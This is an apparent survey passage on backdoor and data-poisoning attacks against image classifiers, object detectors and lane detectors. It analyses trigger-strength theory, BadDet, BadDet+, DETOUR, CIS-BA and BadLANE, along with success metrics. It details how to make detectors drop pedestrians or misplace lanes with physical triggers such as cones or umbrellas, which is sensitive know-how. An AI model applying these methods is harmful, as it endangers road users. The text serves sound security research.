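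Suppose that $r^{\text{poi}} + h$ is 0.001. With a poisoning rate of 1%, the bound is about 0.001 for clean data and 0.1 for triggered data. The bound for triggered data is a hundred times weaker because an error of 0.001 over the whole mixture could fall entirely on the 1% that are triggered. With a rate of 50%, both bounds are 0.002. These bounds are only upper limits on the error, and many experiments at low poisoning rates have had a higher ASR than such a bound guarantees.

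Wang and colleagues also assume that clean data become rarer with distance from the class average in every direction. This holds for a bell curve but is doubtful for photographs. A stamped patch also replaces the pixels underneath, so it doesn't add the same vector to every image. However, the theory can be applied to a network's features instead of its pixels.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculate how strong the trigger must be when only a share $\pi$ of one class is poisoned. They compare a linear classifier with a single artificial neuron that can also learn a squared feature:

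$$f(x) = w \cdot x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u \cdot x)^2 + c$$

In the linear classifier, poisoning tilts the weights towards the trigger by an amount proportional to $\pi a$, where $a$ is the trigger's strength. A triggered input then shifts the output by an amount proportional to $\pi a^2$. In the neuron, $\beta$ grows with $\pi a^2$ and multiplies another $a^2$, so the shift is proportional to $\pi a^4$. The strength needed for a given ASR is therefore

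$$a \propto \pi^{-1/2} \ \text{ (linear)}, \qquad a \propto \pi^{-1/4} \ \text{ (with the learned feature)}$$

With a hundredth of the poison, the linear classifier needs a trigger 10 times as strong, but the neuron needs one only about 3.2 times as strong because it can learn features.

In both cases, clean accuracy changes only in proportion to $\pi^2$, because one class initially gains about as much accuracy as the other loses. A class-by-class test would therefore be more sensitive than a test of average accuracy. However, the measured losses don't grow with the square of the poisoning rate. That would make the loss 16 times as large at 2% as at 0.5%, but ResNet's loss on TinyImageNet only about doubled, from 1.06 to 2.06 points. The calculation assumes unlimited training data and two classes with bell-shaped distributions, and neither assumption holds for TinyImageNet.

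Much of Seddik and Seddik's evidence from image collections is also indirect, because they trained the neuron on random points rather than on the images. They drew these points from normal distributions with the class averages and covariances of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. With 1% poison and a trigger strength of 1, the MNIST version had an ASR of 97% with the learned feature and 15% without. They also report that a neural network needed a weaker trigger when it could learn features than when its features were nearly fixed.

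A stronger trigger in training isn't always better for the attacker. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, keep the test trigger fixed and vary only its strength $a$ in training. For a linear model with squared loss and a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes, the model's response to the trigger is approximately

$$\frac{A a}{B + C a^2}$$

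where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are positive constants that depend on the data and the poisoning rate. With $A = 1$, $B = 4$ and $C = 1$, the response is 0.2 at a strength of 1, 0.25 at 2, and 0.2 again at 4. A very strong trigger needs only a small weight to produce the attacker's label in training, and that small weight isn't enough for a weaker trigger at test time. Clean accuracy keeps rising with $a$, because the poisoned examples become easier to separate from the clean ones.

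Flynn and colleagues found the same pattern in a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, with a 2-by-2-pixel corner trigger in 5% of the images. The result also fits Chen and colleagues' experiment, in which a backdoor trained with faint sunglasses was effective when tested with solid ones. Wang and colleagues' conclusion that stronger triggers work better doesn't contradict this result, since they use the same trigger strength in training and testing.

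In all the theories, a trigger works best in a direction in which clean data vary little. Seddik and Seddik write the opposite in their text, but their formula makes the required strength proportional to $1/T$, with $T = \sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}$, where $v$ is the trigger's direction and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the data. Along a principal direction, $T$ is 0.5 if the data's standard deviation is 2, and 2 if it is 0.5, so the trigger can be four times weaker in the second case. The always-dark corner of MNIST images is the limiting case, because its pixels do not vary at all.

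### What the network has learned

Different networks can store a backdoor in different ways. Yu and colleagues plotted the features of clean and triggered images for several CIFAR-10 networks. With a blended trigger, the two groups were separate in a ResNet-18, where the attacker's class had an unusually high bias but not unusually high weights. The groups overlapped in a GoogLeNet, where the attacker's class had the largest weights. The plots reduce hundreds of features to two dimensions, which can distort distances, but the weights and biases are direct measurements.

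In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad and colleagues argue that patterns other than the original trigger activate the same backdoor. They divide a network into a feature extractor $\phi$ and a final classifier $g$, and define the backdoor region as all features that lead to the attacker's label:

$$R_t = \{z : g(z) = y_t\}$$

An alternative trigger is any other change to the image that moves its features into this region with high probability. The backdoor direction $d$ points from the average features of clean images to the average features of the same images with the original trigger.

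Abad and colleagues argue that a network compresses its input, so many different images have similar features. For example, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, while the last layer of their ResNet-18 receives 512. A shift in these features along $d$ raises the score of the attacker's class, whatever pixel change caused it. They say they prove that alternative triggers are inevitable, but they give no theorem, and the argument depends on measured properties of particular networks.

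To test the direction, they moved the features of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images along $d$ in a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor. The average probability of the attacker's class rose from about 7% to 90% at 0.6 of the distance to the triggered features, and to nearly 100% at the full distance. Shifting the features in a single direction is therefore enough to produce the attacker's label. But $R_t$ also contains the features of genuine images of the attacker's class, and the test doesn't show whether the shifted features resemble those or the triggered ones.

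They then used optimisation to search for alternative triggers, changing each colour value by at most 32 on the 0–255 scale. One search optimised only for the attacker's label, while the other also rewarded movement along $d$. The table gives success rates for ResNet-18 networks with a BadNets backdoor.

| Dataset | Original trigger | Search for the label only | Search guided by $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
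| CIFAR-10 | 97.30% | 99.89% | 99.78% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.79% | 98.37% | 96.32% |
| TinyImageNet | 99.64% | 93.20% | 89.48% |

The guided search moved the features further along $d$ but succeeded slightly less often. High success doesn't show that these changes use the backdoor, because optimisation can also push a clean network towards a chosen class, as the adversarial patch did. Abad and colleagues found that the original trigger had no effect on clean networks, but they did not run the targeted searches on them. Doing so would show how much the backdoor contributes.

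By contrast, when the search on CIFAR-10 was for any wrong label, the attacker's class was among the least common results. Abad and colleagues conclude that the backdoor region is not close to most clean images, so the small changes that cause ordinary mistakes are unlikely to expose it.

The alternative triggers also differed for every image, whereas a BadNets patch works on almost any image. Abad and colleagues say that the strongest evidence for their account would be a single alternative pattern that works across many images and models. If their account is right, making a network ignore the original trigger does not necessarily remove the backdoor.

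## Object detectors: wrong classes and missing objects

An object detector outputs a list of boxes instead of one class for the whole image, so an attacker can try to change a box's class, remove the box, add a new one or move it. Success is also harder to measure on a list, and some early attacks looked much weaker when other researchers measured them differently.

### Scoring a list of boxes

To decide whether a detector has found an object, researchers compare its box with one that a person drew around the object. The intersection over union (IoU) is the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover:

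$$\text{IoU}(B_p, B_t) = \frac{\text{area}(B_p \cap B_t)}{\text{area}(B_p \cup B_t)}$$

Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high. A predicted box of the same size, 20 pixels too far to the right, shares 16,000 pixels with the true box. Together the boxes cover 24,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.67. If the predicted box is 50 pixels too far to the right, the IoU is 0.33. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the detector counts as having found the pedestrian in the first case but not in the second.

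A detection is correct if its box passes the threshold and its class is right. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Both depend on the confidence cut-off, the minimum score a box needs to count. Average precision (AP) summarises precision and recall across all cut-offs as the area under the curve of precision against recall.

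Take a test set with four dogs. In order of confidence, the detector reports dog A, dog B, dog A again and dog C, and it misses dog D. The second box on dog A counts as an error, so precision is 1 when the detector finds dogs A and B but 3/4 by the time it finds dog C. Each dog adds a quarter to recall, which gives

$$\text{AP} = 0.25 \cdot 1 + 0.25 \cdot 1 + 0.25 \cdot 0.75 \approx 0.69$$

Without the duplicate, the detector would have found the same three dogs, but AP would be 0.75. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. Some papers calculate it at an IoU threshold of 0.5, while others average over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which gives lower scores.

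Detectors often propose many boxes for one object. Most then remove the extras with non-maximum suppression (NMS), which keeps the most confident box, deletes any others that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the rest. Many detectors run NMS separately for each class, so a "dog" box and a "person" box on the same dog can both remain. DETR, a transformer-based detector, does not use NMS because its training matches each object with a single prediction.

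### The four aims of BadDet

In *BadDet*, Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) used data poisoning alone to attack Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions and then classifies them, and YOLOv3, which predicts boxes and classes in one pass. The images came from PASCAL VOC (20 classes) and COCO (80 classes), two collections of everyday photographs. The trigger was a small chessboard blended into the image at $\alpha = 0.5$, and the attacker's target class was "person".

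The attacks have four aims. Object generation makes the detector report a nonexistent person around the trigger. Regional misclassification makes it label the object that carries the trigger as a person, with the box unchanged. Global misclassification makes it label every object in the image as a person, using one trigger in the corner. Object disappearance makes it miss a person who carries the trigger.

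In regional misclassification and disappearance, the trigger region depends on the object. Chan and colleagues put the trigger in the top-left corner of the object's box, so its position differed from image to image, and a picture with five eligible objects had five triggers. Its size was fixed at 29 by 29 pixels. In the later *BadDet+* experiments, Dunnett and colleagues also scaled the trigger with the object. For a box of width $w$ and height $h$, the trigger's side was

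$$s = \min(24,\ 0.1 \cdot \min(w, h))$$

and they left out objects for which $s$ was below 4 pixels. A sign 120 pixels wide and 150 high would get a 12-pixel trigger. This imitates a sticker, which looks bigger as the camera approaches, although the cap of 24 pixels breaks the imitation for large objects.

The table gives Chan and colleagues' attack success rates (ASR) in per cent. They counted boxes with a confidence and an IoU above 0.5.

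| Aim | Faster R-CNN, VOC | Faster R-CNN, COCO | YOLOv3, VOC | YOLOv3, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generate a false object | 98.1 | 95.4 | 98.3 | 95.8 |
| Misclassify one object | 88.2 | 62.8 | 75.7 | 59.4 |
| Misclassify all objects | 61.5 | 47.4 | 75.7 | 48.5 |
| Make an object disappear | 67.3 | 80.0 | 55.3 | 57.4 |

Generating an object was easiest, probably because the detector only has to treat the trigger as another kind of object. To make a person disappear, the trigger has to cancel the features of someone who is still visible. Chan and colleagues checked that the chessboard trigger wasn't simply hiding people by testing it on detectors without a backdoor, where fewer than 5% of people disappeared.

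Moving the trigger from the corner to a random place inside the box made almost no difference. With Faster R-CNN on VOC, the attack success rate was 88.3% for regional misclassification and 67.8% for disappearance. But the position was random in both training and testing, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a trigger moves after training.

The attack was much less reliable at making objects of a rarer class disappear. When the target was sheep instead of people, it could poison only 1% of the training images, and the ASR fell to 37.2%.

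The disappearance attack can also succeed with little change in mAP. With Faster R-CNN on COCO, AP for people fell from 56.8% on clean images to 11.2% on triggered ones, while mAP over all 80 classes fell only from 36.9% to 36.1%. People are just one of those classes, so a 45.6-point drop in their AP lowers the mean by about 0.6 points.

### Two labels on one object

Chan and colleagues counted a misclassification as successful if the attacker's class appeared on the object. Dunnett and colleagues noticed that the correct class could appear there as well, so they added the true detection rate (TDR), the share of triggered objects that the detector still reports under their correct class. If 100 triggered dogs all get a "person" box and 60 of them keep their "dog" box, the ASR is 100% and the TDR is 60%. The harm depends on how the rest of the system handles the conflicting boxes.

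Dunnett and colleagues repeated BadDet's regional misclassification attack on COCO with three detectors, placing the trigger in the middle of the object and testing one object at a time. The table compares BadDet with their own attack, BadDet+. All figures are percentages, and mAP is measured on clean images and averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Detector | mAP, no backdoor | BadDet: mAP | BadDet: ASR | BadDet: TDR | BadDet+: mAP | BadDet+: ASR | BadDet+: TDR |
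|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 39.2 | 36.09 | 99.45 | 75.94 | 38.19 | 99.28 | 2.78 |
| Faster R-CNN | 37.0 | 35.00 | 99.48 | 44.74 | 36.22 | 99.45 | 3.18 |
| DINO | 50.4 | 46.08 | 99.26 | 58.34 | 44.69 | 97.27 | 1.54 |

The two attacks have nearly equal attack success rates (ASR), but ASR doesn't measure whether the detector also gives an object its correct label. With BadDet on FCOS, 99.45% of the objects got the false label and 75.94% got the correct one, so at least 75% must have got both.

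The original BadDet paper partly checked whether the correctly labelled boxes disappeared. Chan and colleagues scored the triggered images against the original labels, which should give an mAP near zero if those boxes are gone. For Faster R-CNN, the score fell from 36.1% to 5.3% on COCO, but only from 67.2% to 29.1% on VOC, which already suggested that many correct boxes survived on VOC. The COCO attack seems to have removed correct boxes more thoroughly than the one Dunnett and colleagues reproduced, perhaps because Chan and colleagues used larger triggers and put them on every eligible object at once.

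*AutoDetect* (2025), which tried BadDet on military vehicles, reports ASR instead of mAP for triggered images because the attack changes only the class. That is a good reason to avoid mAP, but without the TDR a reader can't tell whether the false label replaced the correct one.

### The penalty in BadDet+

BadDet changes only the training data, while BadDet+ also adds a penalty to the loss. The penalty applies to predicted boxes that overlap a triggered object and depends on their scores for the object's correct class. It grows as a score rises above a set limit, which pushes high scores down strongly, and has almost no effect on scores well below the limit. Objects without a trigger add no penalty.

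The ordinary loss, computed with the altered labels, determines what replaces the correct class; the penalty does not. For misclassification, the replacement is the attacker's class, and for disappearance it is "background", the label the detector uses for no object. Dunnett and colleagues can therefore treat disappearance as misclassification with background as the target.

BadDet+ requires an attacker who controls the training program, as the dishonest trainer in BadNets did, so comparing it with BadDet means comparing attackers with different powers as well as different methods. Dunnett and colleagues also poisoned 50% of the images for BadDet+, but in most comparisons they used the original papers' lower rates for the earlier attacks. They tested higher rates separately, and BadDet still left duplicate labels with FCOS and Faster R-CNN when they poisoned every eligible image.

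They give a theoretical argument that the penalty should leave clean predictions almost unchanged. It assumes that the trigger activates features absent from clean images, like the trigger feature in the earlier example of a classifier's last layer. On COCO, FCOS and Faster R-CNN fit this prediction fairly well, losing at most 1.2 mAP points. DINO lost about six points, which a customer who knew its usual score would probably notice.

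### Objects that did not disappear

Dunnett and colleagues also re-examined two earlier disappearance attacks. Align, by Cheng and colleagues, puts triggers in the background of training images and leaves the labels unchanged, so the detector learns to associate the trigger with the absence of an object. UBA, by Luo and colleagues, gives triggered objects bounding boxes of zero width and height. Dunnett and colleagues tried to improve Align by varying the trigger's size and UBA by removing the boxes. These are the COCO results, again in per cent.

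| Attack | ASR: FCOS | ASR: Faster R-CNN | ASR: DINO | Clean mAP: FCOS | Clean mAP: Faster R-CNN | Clean mAP: DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | – | – | – | 39.2 | 37.0 | 50.4 |
| Align | 33.36 | 38.23 | 32.16 | 35.27 | 35.69 | 44.09 |
| Align, varied sizes | 55.24 | 61.94 | 79.92 | 35.52 | 35.06 | 38.49 |
| UBA | 28.65 | 44.36 | 97.89 | 37.59 | 20.41 | 41.58 |
| UBA, boxes removed | 35.13 | 39.65 | 97.43 | 37.34 | 36.55 | 38.01 |
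| BadDet+ | 96.95 | 98.46 | 97.60 | 37.99 | 36.07 | 44.43 |

Align's low success is partly due to trigger size. Its original evaluation used the same fixed trigger size in training and testing. Under those conditions, Dunnett and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 62% on Faster R-CNN, but this fell to 38% when the test trigger scaled with the object. Varying the trigger size in training removed this gap.

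Luo and colleagues judged UBA by mAP on triggered images, taking a low score to mean that objects had vanished. On FCOS, UBA lowered mAP to 4.89%, but its ASR was 28.65%, so the detector still found about 71% of the triggered objects. Dunnett and colleagues saw many duplicate boxes, along with phantom boxes near the objects. Both lower precision, as the second box on dog A did. Some of the difference may also come from the tests, since the mAP test put a trigger on every object and the ASR test on one at a time.

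They conclude that poisoning data is not enough to make objects disappear reliably. The table supports this for FCOS and Faster R-CNN, but on DINO both versions of UBA had an ASR of about 97%. They lowered clean mAP more than BadDet+ did, though a buyer without a baseline to compare with might not notice.

Making objects disappear is usually harder than getting them misclassified, plausibly because of how detectors train. A detector makes a vast number of background predictions for every real object, so relabelling a few triggered objects as background adds little to that part of the loss and trains the backdoor only weakly. The BadDet+ penalty, by contrast, acts directly on the triggered objects.

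### Fixed and random places on traffic signs

COCO images are too crowded for random trigger placement, so Dunnett and colleagues compared fixed and random placement on the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset (MTSD), a collection of street photographs. For the fixed condition, they trained separate detectors with triggers high on the sign, low on it or in both places, and averaged the results. For the random condition, the trigger could be anywhere in the sign's box in both training and testing. Each cell below gives the fixed result first and the random result second, in per cent.

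| Detector (mAP without backdoor) | Attack | Clean mAP | ASR | TDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS (58.5) | BadDet | 55.19 / 53.53 | 93.25 / 84.90 | 34.46 / 66.96 |
| FCOS | BadDet+ | 56.43 / 55.86 | 96.41 / 93.13 | 6.75 / 16.96 |
| Faster R-CNN (55.3) | BadDet | 48.74 / 47.48 | 95.74 / 93.96 | 85.74 / 97.87 |
| Faster R-CNN | BadDet+ | 53.98 / 53.46 | 97.77 / 97.04 | 4.12 / 9.13 |
| DINO (59.3) | BadDet | 58.10 / 54.10 | 94.05 / 83.39 | 5.77 / 14.35 |
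| DINO | BadDet+ | 57.02 / 53.35 | 95.74 / 90.43 | 2.00 / 5.39 |
| YOLOv5 (60.9) | BadDet | 56.28 / 54.94 | 96.57 / 93.25 | 3.14 / 7.64 |
| YOLOv5 | BadDet+ | 57.76 / 57.23 | 91.97 / 87.04 | 7.54 / 14.00 |

The most extreme case is Faster R-CNN with random placement, where BadDet's ASR was almost 94% but 98% of the signs kept their correct label. The backdoor added a false box to nearly every sign and removed hardly any correct boxes.

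On YOLOv5, the older BadDet outperformed BadDet+ in both conditions, with a higher ASR and a lower TDR, but it reduced clean mAP by about 1.5 to 2.3 points more. Dunnett and colleagues suggest that YOLOv5's ordinary loss already penalises even moderate scores for a wrong class, so the extra penalty duplicates its effect and may push the scores to unhelpful extremes.

They also suggest that BadDet removes correct labels more easily when training matches each object with one prediction, as in DINO, rather than several, as in Faster R-CNN. This fits the traffic-sign results, where BadDet's TDR on DINO was low, but not the COCO results, where the TDR was 58% on DINO and 45% on Faster R-CNN.

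In the disappearance attack, BadDet+ had an ASR of 93% to 98% with fixed placement and 84% to 92% with random placement. The ASR of UBA with the boxes removed fell from 59% with fixed placement to 28% with random placement on FCOS, and from 65% to 17% on YOLOv5. It barely worked on Faster R-CNN with either placement. On DINO, however, its ASR was 94% with fixed placement and 87% with random placement, with higher clean mAP than BadDet+ and without the attacker controlling training.

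Dunnett and colleagues also tested the detectors on photographed signs, where the attack's success rate was mostly lower. They found that brief retraining on clean images often left the backdoor working.

### A mug across the whole image

In the DETOUR experiments, Liu and colleagues tested whether a trigger could work almost anywhere in an image. They trained DETR detectors on COCO images, some of which contained a mug photographed from different angles and pasted in at different places and sizes. For comparison, they trained other detectors with a fixed BadNets-style patch in the top-left corner. Like BadDet+, DETOUR assumes an attacker who controls training. The poisoning rate was 30% for misclassification and 70% for disappearance.

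The test moved a 50-by-50-pixel trigger across 640-by-640-pixel images in steps of 50 pixels, with a random view of the mug at each position. Over six attack aims, the average attack success rate in the top-left corner was about 94% for both the mug and the fixed patch. Averaged over all positions, it was 91.35% for the mug and 20.54% for the patch. The gap was wider when the aim was to turn all objects into people, at 82.60% for the mug and 4.45% for the patch.

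Position, size and viewing angle all varied together in the mug's training, so this comparison does not separate their effects. A smaller experiment varied only the position of a patch. Training with two positions instead of one raised the average ASR over the image from 5.9% to between 17.4% and 47.4%, depending on the pair, though the patch still worked best near the training positions. In another experiment, which varied only the patch's size at test time, a patch trained at 50 pixels had an ASR of about 70% when enlarged to 100 pixels, but less than 10% when reduced to 10.

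Clean mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 was 72.24% without a backdoor and between 70.04% and 72.15% for five of the six aims. It fell to 64.44% when the mug was meant to generate objects of random classes. The researchers pasted the mug in digitally, and the test views seem to come from the same photographs as the training views. It is therefore unclear how well the backdoor would respond to a new angle or to a real mug in front of a camera.

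DETOUR and BadDet+ also define ASR differently. For misclassification, DETOUR counts an image as a success if at least one object gets the wrong class, while BadDet+ counts each object separately. Suppose the trigger changes each object's class with a probability of 30%, independently of the others. For images with five objects, the ASR would be $1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%$ under DETOUR's rule and 30% under BadDet+'s. For disappearance, DETOUR's rule lowers the score instead, because every targeted object in the image has to vanish. If each of five objects vanishes independently with a probability of 90%, all five vanish only 59% of the time.

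### High success from a broken detector

A detector can also have a high ASR because it has stopped working properly. If it never reports people, every triggered person "disappears". *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) studies detectors that search for objects named in text. In one set of disappearance attacks, all had an ASR of 100%, but many had suppressed the class with or without the trigger. The study therefore counted an attack as successful only if AP for the class fell by at least half when the trigger was present and stayed above the original detector's level on clean images.

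Liu and colleagues had a similar problem when they added a very faint trigger to the image instead of replacing pixels. The backdoor seemed to work with the trigger in almost any position, but on clean images the detector classified only 40% to 60% of objects correctly, compared with more than 90% for a detector without a backdoor. They think the trigger was too weak for the detector to learn, so training taught it to label all sorts of ordinary objects as "person".

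### Two objects as a trigger

Because a detector looks at several objects at once, a backdoor can also depend on how they are arranged. Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *CIS-BA*, used a person under an umbrella as the trigger. Written with coordinates that start at the top left of the image, the condition for the boxes of a person $p$ and an umbrella $u$ is

$$y_u^{\min} < y_p^{\min} < y_u^{\max}, \qquad x_u^{\min} < x_p^{\min}, \qquad x_p^{\max} < x_u^{\max}$$

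The top of the person's box must lie between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box, and the person's box must fit within the umbrella's width. This condition is a yes-or-no test on the scene, like the $Bd$ function described earlier. It is not a pixel-pattern trigger because it specifies no colour or fixed position.

Zhao and colleagues left all the images unchanged. They found 1,779 COCO training images that met the condition, 1.5% of the total, and either relabelled the person as a stop sign or removed the person's label. They then trained YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 normally. Clean mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 fell by at most 0.9 points, from 68.86% to 67.96%. If the 5,000 validation images resemble the training set, about 75 of them also contain the trigger and affect the clean score, but only slightly, because mAP is an average over 80 classes.

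The researchers tested the backdoor on nine videos they filmed themselves. Six varied the lighting, distance and angle, and in these the average ASR was between 98.80% and 99.67%, depending on the detector and the attack's aim. In the other three, the person and umbrella moved in and out of the arrangement that triggers the backdoor.

| Three videos with changing arrangements | YOLOv3 | YOLOv8 |
|---|---|---|
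| Condition met: person reported as a stop sign | 97.96% | 96.56% |
| Condition met: person missing | 95.38% | 95.94% |
| Condition not met: person still reported as a stop sign | 1.13% | 3.92% |
| Condition not met: person still missing | 0.47% | 1.62% |

One of the three videos had a false activation rate of 10.99% on YOLOv8. The errors in that video came from arrangements close to the boundary of the condition, which suggests that the detector learned only an approximation of the rule. The test has about 17,000 frames, but at 60 frames per second that is less than five minutes of video, and neighbouring frames are almost identical. The three videos with changing arrangements used only two people and two umbrellas.

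Zhao and colleagues looked at two of the several grids on which YOLOv3 makes its predictions. On a 40-by-40 grid, the score for "stop sign" rose only around the person under the umbrella and stayed low for the two other people in the picture. On a finer 80-by-80 grid, the score didn't rise, probably because each cell draws on too small an area to include both the person and the umbrella.

*Phantom* (Huo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) uses the overlap of two objects to interfere with non-maximum suppression (NMS). The training adds misleading boxes to the labels and changes how the detector ranks overlapping boxes by confidence, so that NMS keeps the wrong one. One version of the attack shifts an object's box sideways without changing its class. The paper reports attack success rates of 78.5% to 83.1% for these shifts on COCO, across four versions of YOLO. The rates all match fractions with a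 denominator of 65, so the test may have had only 65 cases. The method doesn't work on DETR, which doesn't use NMS.

mAP treats a badly shifted box as both a missed object and a false detection. The pedestrian's box that was 50 pixels off had an IoU of 0.33 and would count as both errors, even though the model detected the pedestrian and classified it correctly. Measuring a mislocation properly requires the distance between the predicted and true positions.

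## Lane detectors: lanes reported in the wrong place

A lane detector outputs positions, so an attack on it succeeds when it reports lanes where the attacker wants them. Researchers usually measure this by counting the predicted points that lie close to the attacker's intended points, but a backdoor that has no effect can still score high on this measure.

### How a detector describes a lane

Most of the experiments use TuSimple, a collection of photographs taken from cars on US highways. Its labels store each lane line as a list of horizontal positions at preset heights in the image, according to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets. The heights are 10 pixels apart (*Eigenlanes*, 2022). For example, a line might be 400 pixels from the left edge in row 700 and 406 pixels in row 690.

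Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, divide lane detectors into four types.

| Type | How it finds a lane line | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | Labels every pixel as lane line or background, then extracts lines from the labels | SCNN, RESA |
| Row-wise classification | Picks the most likely position of each line in each row | UltraFast, UFLD v2 |
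| Curve fitting | Outputs the coefficients of a curve | PolyLaneNet |
| Anchor-based | Starts from preset straight lines and predicts the sideways distance to the real one | LaneATT, ADNet |

PolyLaneNet, by Tabelini, Berriel and colleagues (2020), normally describes a line's shape with just four numbers, the coefficients of

$$p(y) = a_0 + a_1 y + a_2 y^2 + a_3 y^3$$

where $y$ is the row and $p(y)$ the horizontal position. All four types of output can be converted to points, so an attacker can poison one set of labels without knowing which type of detector the victim will train.

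On TuSimple, a predicted point is correct if it lies within 20 pixels of the labelled one. Clean accuracy is the number of correct points divided by the number of labelled points:

$$\text{ACC} = \frac{\sum_i C_i}{\sum_i S_i}$$

Here $C_i$ and $S_i$ are the two counts for image $i$. If the label is at 400, a prediction of 415 is correct and one of 425 is wrong. Zhang and colleagues use the same formula for the attack success rate (ASR), but compare the predictions on triggered images with the attacker's altered labels.

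### Four ways to alter the labels

In the BadLANE paper, Zhang and colleagues define four aims, each as a change to a lane line with points $p_1, \dots, p_m$:

- **Disappearance** removes every point, so the label contains no lanes.
- **Straightening** keeps the first points $p_1, \dots, p_k$, fits a straight line to them and moves the remaining points onto it. A bend then looks like a straight road.
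- **Rotation** turns the line around its starting point $p_1$ by an angle $\alpha$, usually 4.5° in their experiments.
- **Shifting** moves every point sideways by $\beta$ pixels, so $p'_j = p_j + (\beta, 0)$. Their main experiments use $\beta = 60$.

They discard any points that end up outside the image.

The same shift in pixels covers more distance on the road the further it is from the car. Suppose a lane 3.7 metres wide spans 740 pixels at the bottom of the image but 100 pixels further up the road. A shift of 60 pixels is then 30 centimetres close to the car and 2.2 metres further ahead.

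Rotation has little effect near the car. If a line runs straight up the image, turning it by 4.5° moves a point 100 pixels from its start by about 8 pixels, which is within the 20-pixel tolerance, and a point 300 pixels from its start by about 24 pixels, which is outside it.

### Two traffic cones

Han, Xu and colleagues made the first backdoor attack on lane detectors in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022). Their trigger was two traffic cones close together, one upright and one lying on its side, in the neighbouring lane near the boundary. The researchers found no such arrangement in common traffic datasets. They assumed an attacker who can alter a small share of the training data, such as a company hired to label it.

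They measured success by an angle. From the car's position $P_s$, they drew one line to the true destination $P_g$ and another to the predicted destination $P_t$. Each destination is the midpoint between the far ends of the two lane boundaries. The rotation angle is the angle between the two lines:

$$\alpha = \arccos \frac{\overrightarrow{P_sP_g} \cdot \overrightarrow{P_sP_t}}{\|\overrightarrow{P_sP_g}\|\,\|\overrightarrow{P_sP_t}\|}$$

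If the true destination is 420 pixels straight ahead in the image and the predicted one is 180 pixels to its left, the angle is about 23°.

Han and colleagues poisoned 20 to 100 of TuSimple's 3,626 training images (0.6% to 2.8%) and tested each detector on 50 images with the cones. The table gives the average rotation angle.

| Detector | No backdoor | 20 poisoned images | 100 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|
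| SCNN | 1.2° | 22.3° | 24.6° |
| LaneATT | 0.9° | 24.6° | 25.4° |
| UltraFast | 0.8° | 15.8° | 20.8° |
| PolyLaneNet | 3.1° | 23.4° | 24.6° |

Twenty images produced nearly the full effect on three of the four detectors. On the same 50 scenes without cones, the backdoored detectors' angles were as small as those of detectors without a backdoor. In another version of the attack, the poisoned photographs look correctly labelled to a human inspector and become misleading only when the training program shrinks them. This version gave angles of 21° to 35°.

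The angle has no sign, so a swing to the left counts the same as one to the right. Zhang and colleagues object that a larger angle doesn't mean the lanes are closer to where the attacker wanted them. Han and colleagues had already warned of the opposite problem, that two attacks with the same share of matching points can affect the car very differently.

They also tried the attack on two real vehicles. In one run, an unmanned ground vehicle mistook a right turn for a left turn and hit roadside trees. These trials are demonstrations and do not give a success rate.

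### Scattered brown pixels

Zhang and colleagues argued that a trigger with a fixed shape and position would fail as the car moved and the weather changed. BadLANE therefore uses brown pixels scattered at random. On TuSimple, they compared it with the cones, a white BadNets patch and a small blended picture. Every trigger had 900 pixels, and the poisoning rate was 10%. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent for LaneATT, with the lanes shifted by 60 pixels.

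| Change to the trigger or scene | White patch | Blended picture | Cones | BadLANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.88 | 93.32 | 94.18 | 94.43 |
| Position | 53.44 | 52.63 | 55.30 | 86.52 |
| Shape | 84.23 | 88.68 | 85.10 | 94.38 |
| Viewpoint | 85.59 | 75.38 | 64.10 | 94.41 |
| Size | 62.88 | 56.94 | 92.73 | 93.00 |
| Sunlight | 76.82 | 54.40 | 51.36 | 92.03 |
| Shadow | 52.29 | 65.62 | 52.41 | 94.07 |
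| Rain | 81.47 | 78.68 | 78.55 | 93.78 |
| Snow | 71.39 | 66.05 | 60.29 | 92.42 |

Clean accuracy was about 95% for all four backdoored detectors, compared with 95.78% without a backdoor. The four triggers worked equally well when nothing was changed, but only BadLANE stayed above 86% in every condition.

The mud attack was also the only one trained with varied positions, shapes and weather. The test therefore shows the value of varying the trigger during training, as earlier experiments on classifiers did, but not that mud is a better trigger than cones. A fairer comparison would train the cone attack with varied positions and weather too.

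### What a failed attack scores

The moved white patch has an ASR of 53%, but other figures from the same experiment suggest that it fails completely.

PolyLaneNet apparently never learned the white patch. Its ASR was 52.60% with the patch in the same place as in training, and between 52.75% and 52.91% in all eight changed conditions. With the blended picture, its ASR was about 53% throughout. If these triggers had worked even partly, moving them or changing the weather should have affected the ASR. The lowest scores for the older attacks on the other three detectors were also between 51% and 53%. These results suggest that a detector that ignores the trigger scores about 53%, although Zhang and colleagues do not propose this interpretation.

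Random cropping during training probably explains why PolyLaneNet missed the patch. Tabelini and colleagues trained it mostly on random 1152-by-648-pixel crops of the 1280-by-720 frames, and Zhang and colleagues kept each detector's original settings. About 90% of such crops would completely exclude a 30-by-30 patch in the bottom-right corner. The cones stood on the road, where fewer crops would remove them, and their ASR on PolyLaneNet was 89.15%.

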